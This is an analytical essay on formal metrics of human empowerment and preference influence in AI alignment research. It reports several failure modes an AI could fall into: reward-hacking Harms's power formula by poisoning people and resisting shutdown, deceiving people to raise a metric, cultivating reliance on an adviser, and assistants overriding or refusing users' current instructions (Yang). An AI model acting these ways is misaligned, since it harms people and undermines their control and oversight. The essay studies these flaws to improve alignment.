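local power(*x*, *v*) = *E*[*v*(*d*)] − *E*[*v*(*d′*)],

where *E* means the average and the two outcomes arise as follows:

- For *d*, the person acts on *v*, but anything that responds directly to the person's values, such as a servant who reads faces, responds to *v′*. In symbols, *a* comes from *P*(*A* | *x*, *v*) and *d* from *P*(*D* | *x*, *v′*, *a*).
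- For *d′*, the action and the direct response both come from *v′*. In symbols, *a′* comes from *P*(*A* | *x*, *v′*) and *d′* from *P*(*D* | *x*, *v′*, *a′*).

*P* is the best available model of the world. We judge both outcomes, *d* and *d′*, by *v*. The average of *v*(*d*) measures how much good the person's action does by itself, when nothing else reveals their values. The average of *v*(*d′*) measures how well those values would fare if somebody with different values acted instead. Subtracting it removes good results that would have happened anyway, like the rain for the farmer who happened to want it.

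This is a dependence measure with an extra requirement, which is that the person's influence has to pass through what the person does.

### Queen Alice's dinner

Harms's example is a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her broccoli, cake or pizza. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values these foods at −50, 10 and 80 respectively. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The servants ignore her body language and bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time.

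She gets pizza with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. The average value of her dinner is therefore

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 + 0.1775 × (−50) = 44.5.

For the comparison, suppose *Q* gives each food a random whole number between −100 and 100. Each food is then equally likely to be the favourite, so a random queen's orders would bring each food a third of the time. By Alice's values, the average result is worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31.

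The table adds three other sets of servants. The contrary ones, who bring anything except what she orders, are not in Harms's example.

| Servants | How often Alice gets pizza | *E*[*v*(*d*)] | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey 70% of the time | 64.5% | 44.5 | 31.2 |
| Always obey | 90% | 70 | 56.7 |
| Bring anything but the order | 5% | −15 | −28.3 |
| Read her wishes, ignore her orders | 100% | 13.3 | 0 |

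The contrary servants give Alice negative power, like the father in Dahl's example whose son goes swimming whenever he hears the word "mow". The servants who read her wishes would have brought the same dinner whatever she had ordered. In the formula they respond to *v′*, so both averages are 13.3 and her power is 0. She would still score perfectly on a measure of satisfaction, because they bring her pizza every night.

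Harms built the formula to produce this result. He rejected an earlier version, which compared Alice's action with doing nothing, because an AI that watched her body language could arrange the world to suit her no matter what she did.

By this measure, Abizadeh's godfather, whose henchmen carry out his wishes before he speaks, also has no power unless they would obey him if he did speak. That result is odd for a godfather, but the emphasis on actions makes sense when the servant is an AI. If Alice's servants misread her face, she cannot correct them, because they ignore what she says.

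### Why the values come from a fixed distribution

To apply the measure to Rosa, who chooses between a market and a concert, suppose the event she wants is worth 1 and the other 0, and that under *Q* she is equally likely to want either. If the town office follows nine requests in ten, she gets the event she wants with probability 0.9. Her power is 0.4, the difference between 0.9 and the 0.5 probability she would have if someone with random wants filed the request.

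The power score is still 0.4 after the mayor's newsletter has made her want a market 98% of the time, because the formula draws wants from *Q* rather than from what she now wants. The dependence score didn't reflect this kind of influence either, but Harms had a reason for accepting that.

Suppose we drew both *v* and *v′* from Rosa's actual wants instead. If she wants a market in a share *p* of months, the two draws differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Each time they differ, the gap between the two averages is 0.8. Her average power is then

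1.6*p*(1 − *p*),

which is 0.4 when *p* is a half and only about 0.03 when *p* is 0.98. This version would notice the newsletter. But it would also give 0.03 to a resident who had loved markets since childhood, even though the office would hold a concert if she asked for one. An AI that wanted to raise her score could do so by scrambling her tastes until she wanted a concert half the time.

Harms identifies this problem. If the actual values are certain, *v′* always equals *v*, so the two averages are the same and the person has no power. An AI can increase power by making people's values more random when power is positive, or more uniform when it is negative. Drawing values from a distribution fixed in advance removes both incentives. Voting theorists do something similar when they assume that each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no.

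Harms gave simpler values more weight in *Q*, since infinitely many possible value functions can't all be equally likely. He admitted that this choice was somewhat arbitrary. For his purposes, *Q* mainly needed to be something nobody could change by changing people.

He also fixed the environment before varying the values, to deal with a case much like the coin-tossing mayors. In this case, an AI uses a random number to decide both what a person will want and what the world will be like. Once we fix the number, varying the person's values changes nothing, so the person has no power.

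### What the score rewards and what it ignores

Harms averages local power over values drawn from *Q* to get a person's power in a given environment. The AI's *empowerment* score is the person's expected power under the AI's policy minus their expected power if the AI did nothing.

An AI that maximises this score has a reason to help its principal express her wants clearly, because her actions then depend more closely on her values. It also has a reason not to dictate what she asks for. If pizza is the easiest food to provide and the AI makes Alice order it regardless of what she wants, her orders no longer depend on her values, and her power falls to 0. The mayor who visits Rosa to talk her out of a concert would lower Rosa's score in the same way, if we set what she wants before the visit and trace the effects of that want forward.

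Maximising this score also makes an AI wait for instructions. Suppose the AI knows that its principal almost certainly wants to switch it off. It will shut down when she tells it to, but not before, because switching itself off early would leave it unable to carry out the orders she would give if she had other values.

This reasoning works badly over longer periods. If the AI adds up the principal's power at many different times, shutting down today leaves her without its help tomorrow, when, under the formula, she might want anything. The AI might therefore refuse to shut down or to spend resources. Evidence about what she is likely to want tomorrow wouldn't help, since the formula doesn't take it into account. Harms thought the AI should give much more weight to the present but did not work out a full solution.

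Harms also said that a fixed *Q* does not protect anyone's values. It removes the reward for changing them, but adds no penalty. Suppose an AI could send Rosa on a course that taught her to fill in the request form perfectly, so that the office followed 99% of her requests, but the course also left her wanting only markets. Her power would rise from 0.4 to 0.49, so the AI would send her. Even if the AI could prevent the change in her values with some extra effort, the score would give it no reason to do so. Harms therefore multiplied empowerment by a factor that falls when the principal's values differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, though he considered that factor inadequate.

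### The cook who poisons satisfied guests

In 2025 Harms announced that the power formula itself had a disastrous flaw, which he had noticed while working on a toy problem at another researcher's request. To show it, he made two simplifications. People's actions reveal their values exactly, and the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome it likes. We can then describe the AI by a function *f*, which takes the values it reads directly and the values it infers from the action, in that order, and returns an outcome. Power becomes

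*E*[*v*(*f*(*v′*, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v′*))].

Harms had expected an AI to maximise this by doing what people's actions showed they wanted. In *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v*)), the action reveals *v*, so obeying it gives the best result. He knew that the AI could also gain by lowering *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v′*)), which is subtracted, but the AI sees only *v′* there, and he thought it couldn't do much damage to values it couldn't see. He also thought that disobeying people would lower *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v*)).

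He had overlooked that the AI can compare the two things it sees. It can obey when they differ and, when they match, make the world as bad as possible by the standards of most values in *Q*.

In an invented example, a cook can serve any of three dishes or poison. Each possible guest values one dish at 100, the other two at 0 and poison at −100, and *Q* makes each dish equally likely to be the favourite. Guests always order their favourite, which the cook can also tell from their faces. An obedient cook serves whatever the guest orders. A treacherous cook serves the order if it differs from the favourite shown by the guest's face, and poison if the two match.

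For the obedient cook, *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v*)) is always 100. The average of *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v′*)) is 33.3, since a random guest orders the right dish for *v* a third of the time. Power is the difference, 66.7.

For the treacherous cook, the face and the order in *f*(*v′*, *v*) come from separate draws. They differ two-thirds of the time, which scores 100, and agree one-third of the time, which scores −100, for an average of 33.3. In *f*(*v′*, *v′*) they always agree, so the cook serves poison every time and the average is −100. Power is the difference, 33.3 − (−100) = 133.3, which is twice what the obedient cook achieves.

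The poison doesn't change the cook's score in the one-third of cases where *v* and *v′* are the same, because the formula subtracts a number from itself. In all other cases the poison appears only in the subtracted term, where it raises the score. The formula thus rewards the treacherous cook for obeying orders that don't match the guests' faces, which hardly ever occur outside the calculation. Real guests order what their faces show they want, so the cook poisons them all.

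A far more powerful AI would have the same incentive on a larger scale. Harms concluded that it would make itself incorrigible and then ruin as much of the world as it could, in whatever ways most possible people would hate.

Hiding guests' faces from the cook would stop this trick but not remove the incentive behind it. Suppose the cook can burn down the bakery whenever someone orders pizza, and pizza lovers don't care. This lowers *v*(*d′*) for everyone who prefers cake without lowering *v*(*d*) for those who ordered pizza, so the score goes up. Harms noticed in 2024 that his formula might reward an AI for making one person's ideal world terrible by other people's standards, but hadn't decided how much to worry about it.

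### Two patches

The simplest repair is to drop the subtraction and maximise *E*[*v*(*d*)], but Harms saw a new danger in this. When an order is ambiguous, the AI would do best by serving whatever values are most common in *Q*. If more resources would help it serve most values in *Q*, the AI might seize resources while it waited for clearer instructions. Without the subtraction, the score would also count luck again, so a farmer would get credit for rain if most values in *Q* favoured rain.

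His other repair keeps the subtraction but adds a third randomly drawn set of values, *v\**. In the subtracted part, the action still comes from *v′*, but the AI reads *v\** directly. The face and the order then come from separate draws on both sides of the minus sign, so the cook can't tell which side it is on by checking whether they match.

| Score | Obedient cook | Treacherous cook |
|---|---|---|
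| Original formula | 66.7 | 133.3 |
| No subtraction | 100 | 33.3 |
| Third set of values | 66.7 | 44.4 |

Under both repairs, the obedient cook scores higher. But the treacherous cook loses points only when separate draws happen to match, which is rare and becomes rarer as the menu grows. With 1,000 dishes, the third set of values gives the obedient cook 99.9 and the treacherous cook 99.8. A perfect maximiser would still choose obedience, but a system that learned by trial and error might not detect such a small difference, even though every real guest's life depends on the choice.

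Harms thought the version with a third set of values was too complicated and didn't capture what power means. He recommended discarding the formalism except as a cautionary tale, and said the main lesson was not to trust his mathematics. He had given readers the same warning in 2024, but few checked the formula and none of them reported the problem. He still thinks corrigibility is a better goal for AI than a full account of human values.

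The formula had come closer to use than those warnings might suggest. Earlier in 2025, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) set out several ways to train language models to be corrigible. In one, AI agents would maximise a formal metric, for which the paper cited Harms's work, while interacting with simulated principals. Developers would then train language models on the agents' successful runs. An agent that learned to infer a simulated principal's values from anything besides instructions could have behaved like the treacherous cook, and its runs would have counted as successes under the metric.

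### Leaving nobody worse off

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, also describes power in terms of many possible goals, but without a randomly chosen rival. Turner's POWER (capitalised as a technical term) is a person's average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution. The servants who read Alice's wishes would give her a lot of POWER, because she would get her favourite food whatever it was.

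Turner's idea of *non-obstruction* replaces the average with a condition on each goal. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal *g* in the set,

*V*(*g*, AI on) ≥ *V*(*g*, AI off),

where *V* is how well a person who has that goal will do, given how that person would really behave. In Turner's example, people without the AI can choose between doughnuts and dogs. If they turn it on, it chooses for them and can also provide pancakes. Whichever it picks, it obstructs somebody, because its choice doesn't depend on what the person wants.

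The condition is stricter than a rule against lowering the average. An AI that added 50 points to each of nine goals and took 100 from a tenth goal would raise the average by 35, but it would be obstructive for the tenth. The poisoning cook fails the condition because every guest would be better off with no cook.

Turner thinks the comparison across goals also reveals manipulation. If you ask an AI for help buying shoes and end up with blue ones no matter which shoes you had in mind, it has probably manipulated you. The comparison works because the goal that *V* uses stays the same while the AI acts.

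We can apply the condition to Rosa by letting an AI send the newsletter. In a month when she would have wanted a concert, she has a 90% chance of getting one if the AI is off. If it is on, the newsletter changes her mind in 48 of every 50 such months and her chance of a concert falls to 13.2%, so the AI is obstructive. But this result requires a model in which reading the newsletter can change what Rosa asks for. If the model instead assumes that someone whose goal is a concert always makes the best plan for getting one, the newsletter does no harm. In the first model, a friend who persuaded her with the truth would also be obstructive.

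Turner offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what we want from AI, and says nobody can work out how a person would behave under every possible goal. The comparison with the AI switched off can also mislead, because an AI that kills everybody counts as non-obstructive if a different AI was about to destroy humanity anyway.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, turn the idea into an objective that an AI can learn to pursue. A goal is a set of situations a person might want to bring about. For each goal *g*, the AI estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that the person would achieve it if they had it, allowing for human mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. The person's power, in bits, is

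*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²,

where the sum covers every goal on the list. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two outcomes, is worth 0.

The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that favours people who have little. With the recommended settings, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any increase in the power of someone else who already has at least 1 bit.

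Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated human from a green square. The human wanted to reach the square, but the AI didn't know this and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the human's way.

As with Harms's formula, the calculation doesn't use the person's actual goal. Rosa has 0.70 bits when the office follows nine requests in ten (the sum is 0.9² + 0.9²), and her score stays the same if the newsletter changes only her goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) presents a later version of the theory and derives almost the same formula from axioms. One axiom requires that power depend only on how achievable the listed goals are, not on which goals they are. Changing someone's goal therefore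 can't directly raise or lower the score.

Indirect effects on measured power depend on how the modeller describes the change. The model also includes habits, which people sometimes follow whatever their goal. Suppose the modeller decides that the newsletter has not changed Rosa's goals but has given her a habit of ticking "market" without thinking, which she follows a fifth of the time. Her chance of getting a concert when she wants one falls from 0.9 to 0.74, and her power falls by about a quarter of a bit, to 0.44 bits. The AI would then have a reason not to send the newsletter. If the modeller instead called the same change in behaviour a new goal, her measured power would not fall, and the AI would not have that reason.

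A further difficulty, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in the 2026 paper, is that mistakes or manipulation could distort the list of goals, for instance by dividing some goals into many more variations than others. If the list had ten kinds of market and one kind of concert, an AI that let Rosa choose any market but never a concert would give her 3.3 bits, while one that let her choose between a concert and a fruit market would give her 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. The result would still depend on how finely the AI's model divides up the world.

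### Raising power with a lie

Beliefs are different from goals, because they affect how well people pursue whatever goal they have. Heitzig and Potham show that an AI maximising their 2025 metric may deceive people about one another. In their example, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and their choices determine their chances of achieving their own goals:

| Choices | Chance for each person |
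|---|---|
| Both defect | 1/6 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | 1/3 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector |
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |

Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, because 1/3 is more than 1/6, while someone who expects cooperation does better by defecting. If both have correct beliefs and neither can gain by changing their choice, one cooperates and the other defects.

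An AI can get a higher score by making each of the two people believe that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and each has a 3/4 chance of success, although they expected only 1/3. The AI's score is higher when the sum of 1/*V*² over the two people is lower. This sum is 10 with correct beliefs and about 3.6 with false ones.

Heitzig and Potham think the higher total might justify the deception, and they are unsure whether such effects are undesirable. But the extra power lasts only as long as both people believe the lie. If each learned that the other was about to cooperate, both would have a reason to defect, and if both did, their chances of success would drop to 1/6. Their success depends on an AI keeping them misinformed, which makes it hard to call them powerful.

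The metric encourages the AI to be honest about its own plans. It assumes people expect the worst action that the AI hasn't ruled out, so the AI can increase their power by making binding promises. No similar assumption discourages the AI from manipulating what people believe about each other. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people expect of others and what the AI predicts those others will do. Without such a penalty, the 2026 version of the metric still allows this manipulation.

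The 2026 paper also proposes a compromise between an AI that ignores people's goals and one that tries to learn them. The AI would weight each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it, rather than counting all goals equally, and would update the weights as it learned more. This would make the AI more useful, since it could concentrate on what people care about. It could also bring back the incentive to change what people want, which a fixed list of goals removes.

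Suppose the weights follow Rosa's actual wants. If the office obeys nine requests in ten, the weighted sum of squared probabilities is 0.81, however often she wants each event. If the office ignores her and always holds a market, the sum equals her satisfaction score, which the newsletter raises from 0.5 to 0.98. An AI that expected its weights to follow her wants would score higher by shaping her wants and ignoring her than by helping the office obey her. With Harms's formula, using actual values rewarded an AI for making wants more random, because the formula subtracts what a random person would get. Here nothing is subtracted, and the AI gains by making people want what they will get anyway. Judging the results of its actions by the weights it had before it acted would remove that incentive, but it would also hold people to what they wanted earlier.

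## Can preferences be fixed at what the person wanted before?

Another repair is to judge a person's control by what they wanted before the influence began. Rosa's score would then depend on whether the event in the square follows what she wanted before she opened the newsletter. The mayor could not raise that score by changing Rosa's mind, because that would not change what she wanted earlier.

### The six cases again

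Suppose a researcher sets Rosa's want at the start of the month, before anyone has contacted her, and then lets everything else happen, including the newsletter and any visits from the mayor. Her dependence on earlier wants is

*D₀ = P(X | do(wanted X at the start)) − P(X | do(wanted Y at the start))*.

In case 1 nobody contacts her, so she requests whatever she wanted at the start and the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, as before. In case 4 the newsletter leaves her wanting a market 98% of the time, whatever she wanted at the start. The chance of a market is 0.884 either way, so the score is 0. Measuring dependence on her current want instead would give the same score in both cases.

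| Case | Dependence on current want | Dependence on earlier want |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obeyed, unshaped | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2. Ignored, unshaped | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Ignored and shaped | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Shaped but obeyed | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5. Coin sets want and event | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Shaped, obeyed and corrected | 0.8 or 0 | 0 |
| Convinced by a friend, obeyed | 0.8 | 0 |

Case 6 no longer has two answers, because the mayor visits after the researcher sets the want. Weaker influence gives scores in between. If the newsletter changed Rosa's mind in half the months when she started out wanting a concert, and never changed it toward a concert, she would score 0.4.

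The last row shows the drawback. If the friend who tells Rosa the truth about the local traders leaves her wanting a market 98% of the time, whatever she wanted before, the arithmetic is the same as in case 4. Rosa scores 0, although she has only listened to a good argument.

Sharma and colleagues' rules for classifying chatbot conversations don't count a change of view as "value judgment distortion" if the user reflects on the chatbot's view and feels that the new position is authentically their own, or if the old view rested on a factual mistake. A measure of how much the outcome depends on what the person wanted at the start can't make either exception, because it uses only the initial want and the final outcome.

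The score can also fall when nobody has influenced anyone. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others answered inconsistently. If, in a fifth of months, Rosa changed her mind for no particular reason between the start of the month and her request, her score in case 1 would drop from 0.8 to 0.48.

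The researcher also has to choose a baseline from before the influence began. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values (2026)*, short conversations with a chatbot made people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, and the shift was still there after 14 days. A researcher who used those people's views from a week after the conversation as the baseline would miss the chatbot's influence. If Rosa has been getting the mayor's newsletter for twenty years, the only preference she has on record that it didn't influence may be one from her childhood.

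### An adviser that only talks

People can lose control to an adviser even if their wants never change. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice, and measures the person's loss by the goals they had at the start. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that such a system, often called an oracle, would be safe because people are free to ignore it. Oberman worries that people will ignore it less and less. For example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later they can't work out the routes alone, though they still want to go to the same places.

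In each round of the model, the person follows the advice with probability *ε* and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The probabilities for the next state of the world are therefore a mixture,

(1 − *ε_t*) *T₀*(*x_t*) + *ε_t* *D*(*x_t*, *m_t*),

where *x_t* is the current state, *T₀* describes what follows if the person acts alone, and *D* describes what follows if they obey the message *m_t*. Reliance on the adviser also changes from round to round:

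*ε_{t+1}* = (1 − *δ*) *ε_t* + *η*(*m_t*)(1 − *ε_t*).

Here *δ* is the rate at which reliance fades, and *η*(*m_t*) is how much a message increases it. Flattering messages might have a high *η*. *ε* grows more slowly as it approaches 1, because less independent behaviour is left.

Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. For a utility function *u*, which gives a number to each result, this is

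*W_u*(*x*, *ε*) = max_π min_σ *V_u*(*x*, *ε*; *π*, *σ*).

The person chooses the plan *π* that does best against the worst possible messages *σ*, and *V_u* is the resulting total value, with later rounds counting for less. The plan covers only the rounds in which the person doesn't defer, and it can't depend on the messages. Oberman proves that, for every *u*, more reliance never increases this guaranteed value, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. Unlike Turner's POWER, the result therefore doesn't need a distribution over possible goals.

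The loss index fixes the utility function at *u₀*, the one the person had at the start:

*Dis_t* = *V*^alone_{u₀}(*x₀*) − *E*[*V_t*^beh].

The first term is what the person could have achieved from the beginning with no adviser. The second is what they can expect from round *t* on, given the messages the adviser actually sends. The difference is the damage from having steered the world into a worse state, plus the guarantee the person has lost through reliance, minus a credit Oberman gives for any help from the adviser beyond the worst case.

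The credit matters when the adviser is kind. Suppose someone follows advice 60% of the time, and the adviser always recommends what that person would have done anyway. Nothing goes wrong, so the index is 0. But if the adviser could instead recommend something worthless, the person could guarantee only 40% of what they now get. Abizadeh's godfather is powerful because his henchmen would still obey him if he wanted something different, whereas this person gets the same results as before only because the adviser happens to be kind.

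### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

In Oberman's main example, a user repeatedly chooses between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy alternative that they value at 0. On their own, they would always choose the hard task. Each round, the adviser's reward is the user's approval of its message plus *ε*. Oberman assumes that this approval is higher when the user relies on the adviser more.

Its two main messages both recommend the easy option. One earns the most immediate approval and leaves reliance unchanged. The other *cultivates* reliance, closing 1% of the gap between *ε* and 1, but earns 0.1 less approval that round. Each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before.

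Suppose reliance starts at 0 and a reset wipes it at the end of each session. A cultivating message in the first round adds 0.01 to the reward in every later round. In a session of *τ* rounds, it therefore returns

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(*τ*−1)).

Over 15 rounds, the adviser gains 0.097 from cultivating reliance, which is less than the 0.1 it loses by doing so. Over 16 rounds, the gain is 0.102. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to cultivate reliance in 16-round sessions but not in 15-round ones, although its reward function is the same in both.

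The harm at sixteen rounds is tiny. With one fewer round left to benefit from it, a second cultivating message isn't worth sending, so the adviser sends only one and reliance reaches just 1%. The losses become serious in longer relationships. If nothing ever resets reliance, the adviser's best strategy is to cultivate for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time. The person can then guarantee themselves only about 0.53 per round, down from 1.

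A safety check at launch would correctly find that the user ignores the adviser, but we couldn't infer anything from that about round 64. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on *ε* limits how much of their guarantee a person can lose, but doesn't repair damage already done. If the cap is 1% and an adviser keeps trying to tip the world into an irreversible bad state, it has a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 rounds. Short sessions remove the reason to cultivate reliance, but they also remove the memory that makes an assistant useful.

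These results come from a deliberately simple model. It leaves out, for example, a driver who hears the recommended turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. It also covers only reliance. Oberman identifies Dahl's "would not otherwise do" with *T₀*, and Bachrach and Baratz's agenda control with the shrinking guarantee. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work, along with Lukes's third dimension of power.

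The person in the model keeps the same utility function throughout, so the index gives the same result whether it uses their initial or their current one. The choice of function would matter if their wants could change. Suppose the adviser gave the person good reasons to prefer the easy option, and they chose it gladly from then on. An index that still used *u₀* would record the loss of everything they had valued.

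### Which version of the person should a system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, had already built a model in which wants do change. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions that Oberman also uses. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, *R_θ*. The label *θ* stands for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The probabilities become

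*T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*),

so an action *a* can change both the state of the world, from *s* to *s′*, and the standard by which the person judges it, from *θ* to *θ′*.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories and would score each showing at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at +100. No policy is best by both standards, so the designer has to decide which set of preferences to serve. The paper compares eight objectives the designer could give the system.

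| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in old views and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still reward influence |
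| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

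If the system serves Bob's preferences as they are at each moment, converting him is worthwhile once there are at least three rounds, because one score of −100 leads to two of +100. If only his final preferences count, converting him is worthwhile even in a single round. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots on human ratings resembles this final-reward objective, since people compare replies after reading them, when flattery may already have swayed them.

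If the system serves Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone, which is the right result here. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, the same objective requires it to keep him one. If he then drifted back to his old views by chance, the system would have to make him a conspiracy theorist again.

Fixing the standard at a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that the system will leave those preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, though poetry would not make him happy. With encouragement from his AI assistant, he would become a poet and then hate it, scoring each round at −10. An assistant that serves the initial Derek should still push him into poetry and keep him there. The assistant has no incentive to change his preferences, but they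 change as a side effect of the life he originally wanted. The incentive test of Everitt and colleagues leaves out side effects of this kind.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing one version of the person. It first requires that

*EU_θ*(policy) ≥ *EU_θ*(doing nothing) for every *θ* the person could reach,

where *EU_θ* is the expected total score by the standards of *θ*. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. The first step resembles Turner's non-obstruction, with the list of goals limited to those the person might come to have. It protects Bob, because his original self vetoes every conspiracy theory. But a Rosa who wants a concert would veto her friend's truthful argument too, since hearing it would cost her most of her concerts.

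Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence look desirable. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is acceptable, just as we can't distinguish Rosa's friend from the mayor using the scores for Rosa. They assume throughout that the designer knows every version of the person's preferences and how each action would change them, so better measurement would not remove the difficulty of choosing an objective. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wants should take priority.

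*Constructive Alignment* replies that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. It proposes letting the system pursue the person's well-being within limits on how their preferences may change. One limit is that the person must not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. This limit alone would allow Bob's conversion, since the converted Bob is delighted. The proposal therefore depends mainly on its other limits, such as the caps on total influence, to prevent manipulation.

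### Held to an old opinion

The objection that earlier wants lock people in is clearest when someone tries to maximise Rosa's new score. The town office could note what she wants on the first of the month, hold that event and ignore anything she says later. Her score would then be 1, compared with 0.8 when the office follows her requests. If the office were still going to follow her later request, an AI system trying to maximise the score would also have a reason to keep her friend from talking to her.

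Some chatbots already behave a little like that office. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected reports from users whose assistants put the users' history ahead of their current instructions. One assistant refused to write another image prompt, listed the user's earlier "final" attempts that day and called the request procrastination.

In an experiment, Yang then gave 360 people the same history with an assistant and the same current instruction. When the assistant wrote a letter of suspension instead of the cancellation they had asked for, 75% sent its letter. Eleven of them still gave cancellation as their final intention. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked. Open resistance at least lets people see that they have a disagreement to settle.

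Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the long-term effect of such assistants on the user's own values. They write *V* for those values, *M* for the assistant's picture of them and *E* for the values that would suit current conditions:

*dV/dt* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

*dM/dt* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

The assistant pulls the user towards its picture with strength *α*, experience pulls the user towards *E* with strength *w*, and the assistant updates its picture at rate *λ*. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up behind them by

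(*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*).

By default, *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If it updated a tenth as fast, the lag would be eleven times as large as without an assistant. An assistant that never updated would come closest to fixing preferences at the start. At the default *w* of 0.05, the equations imply that the user's values would then change only a third as fast as conditions and keep falling further behind. Users might not notice, because in this model they judge an assistant by how well it matches their values, and both sets of values would become outdated together.

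The model assumes that conditions determine which values are best and that assistants pull people towards their past, so some delay is unavoidable. The useful result is that the delay depends on the ratio of *α* to *λ*, so an influential assistant needs to update quickly.

But quick updating can cause lock-in too. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study an AI system that learns its users' beliefs and repeats them back. Each user takes the answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own opinion, and becomes more confident. In their model of one AI system and *N* − 1 users, the group settles on a false belief if

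(*N* − 1)*λ₁λ₂* > 1,

where *λ₁* is how far the system trusts each user and *λ₂* is how far each user trusts the system. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. Learning more strongly from users makes this kind of lock-in more likely. Qiu and colleagues model beliefs about facts, but Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem for preferences. If developers retrained Bob's system on his latest views after his conversion, he would simply ask for more conspiracy theories.

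A person's earlier preferences should sometimes override their later ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. Yang would not count a refusal as lock-in if Alice had authorised the assistant to keep to her rule. That seems right, though it leaves open whether she can withdraw that authority when she is hungry. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment (2025)* treats the general question as an unsolved dilemma: should an AI companion satisfy a person's present preferences or challenge them for the person's long-term benefit?

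Tomašev and colleagues cite two philosophers against freezing preferences. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform people, and an assistant that held someone to their current values might keep them from such experiences. Richard Pettigrew argues that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. Averaging Rosa's two dependence scores would be a similar compromise, but it would give her 0.4 both after reading the mayor's newsletter and after listening to her friend, and no other fixed weights would distinguish the two cases.

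Lock-in is a much more serious problem when Rosa's old wants are used as a target than when they are used only for measurement. The town doesn't have to go back to those wants because of a low score, so the score is useful as a warning, provided nobody treats it as conclusive. It would give fewer false warnings if the baseline included the changes Rosa would have gone through without the mayor, but then the researcher would have to work out what those changes were.

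## Can preferences be fixed at what they would have been without the influence?

Rosa might have changed her mind even if the mayor had left her alone. To allow for this, the third repair defines her baseline preference as what she would have wanted when she filed her request if the mayor had sent nothing. This baseline includes any change she would have gone through anyway, which is called a *natural shift*.

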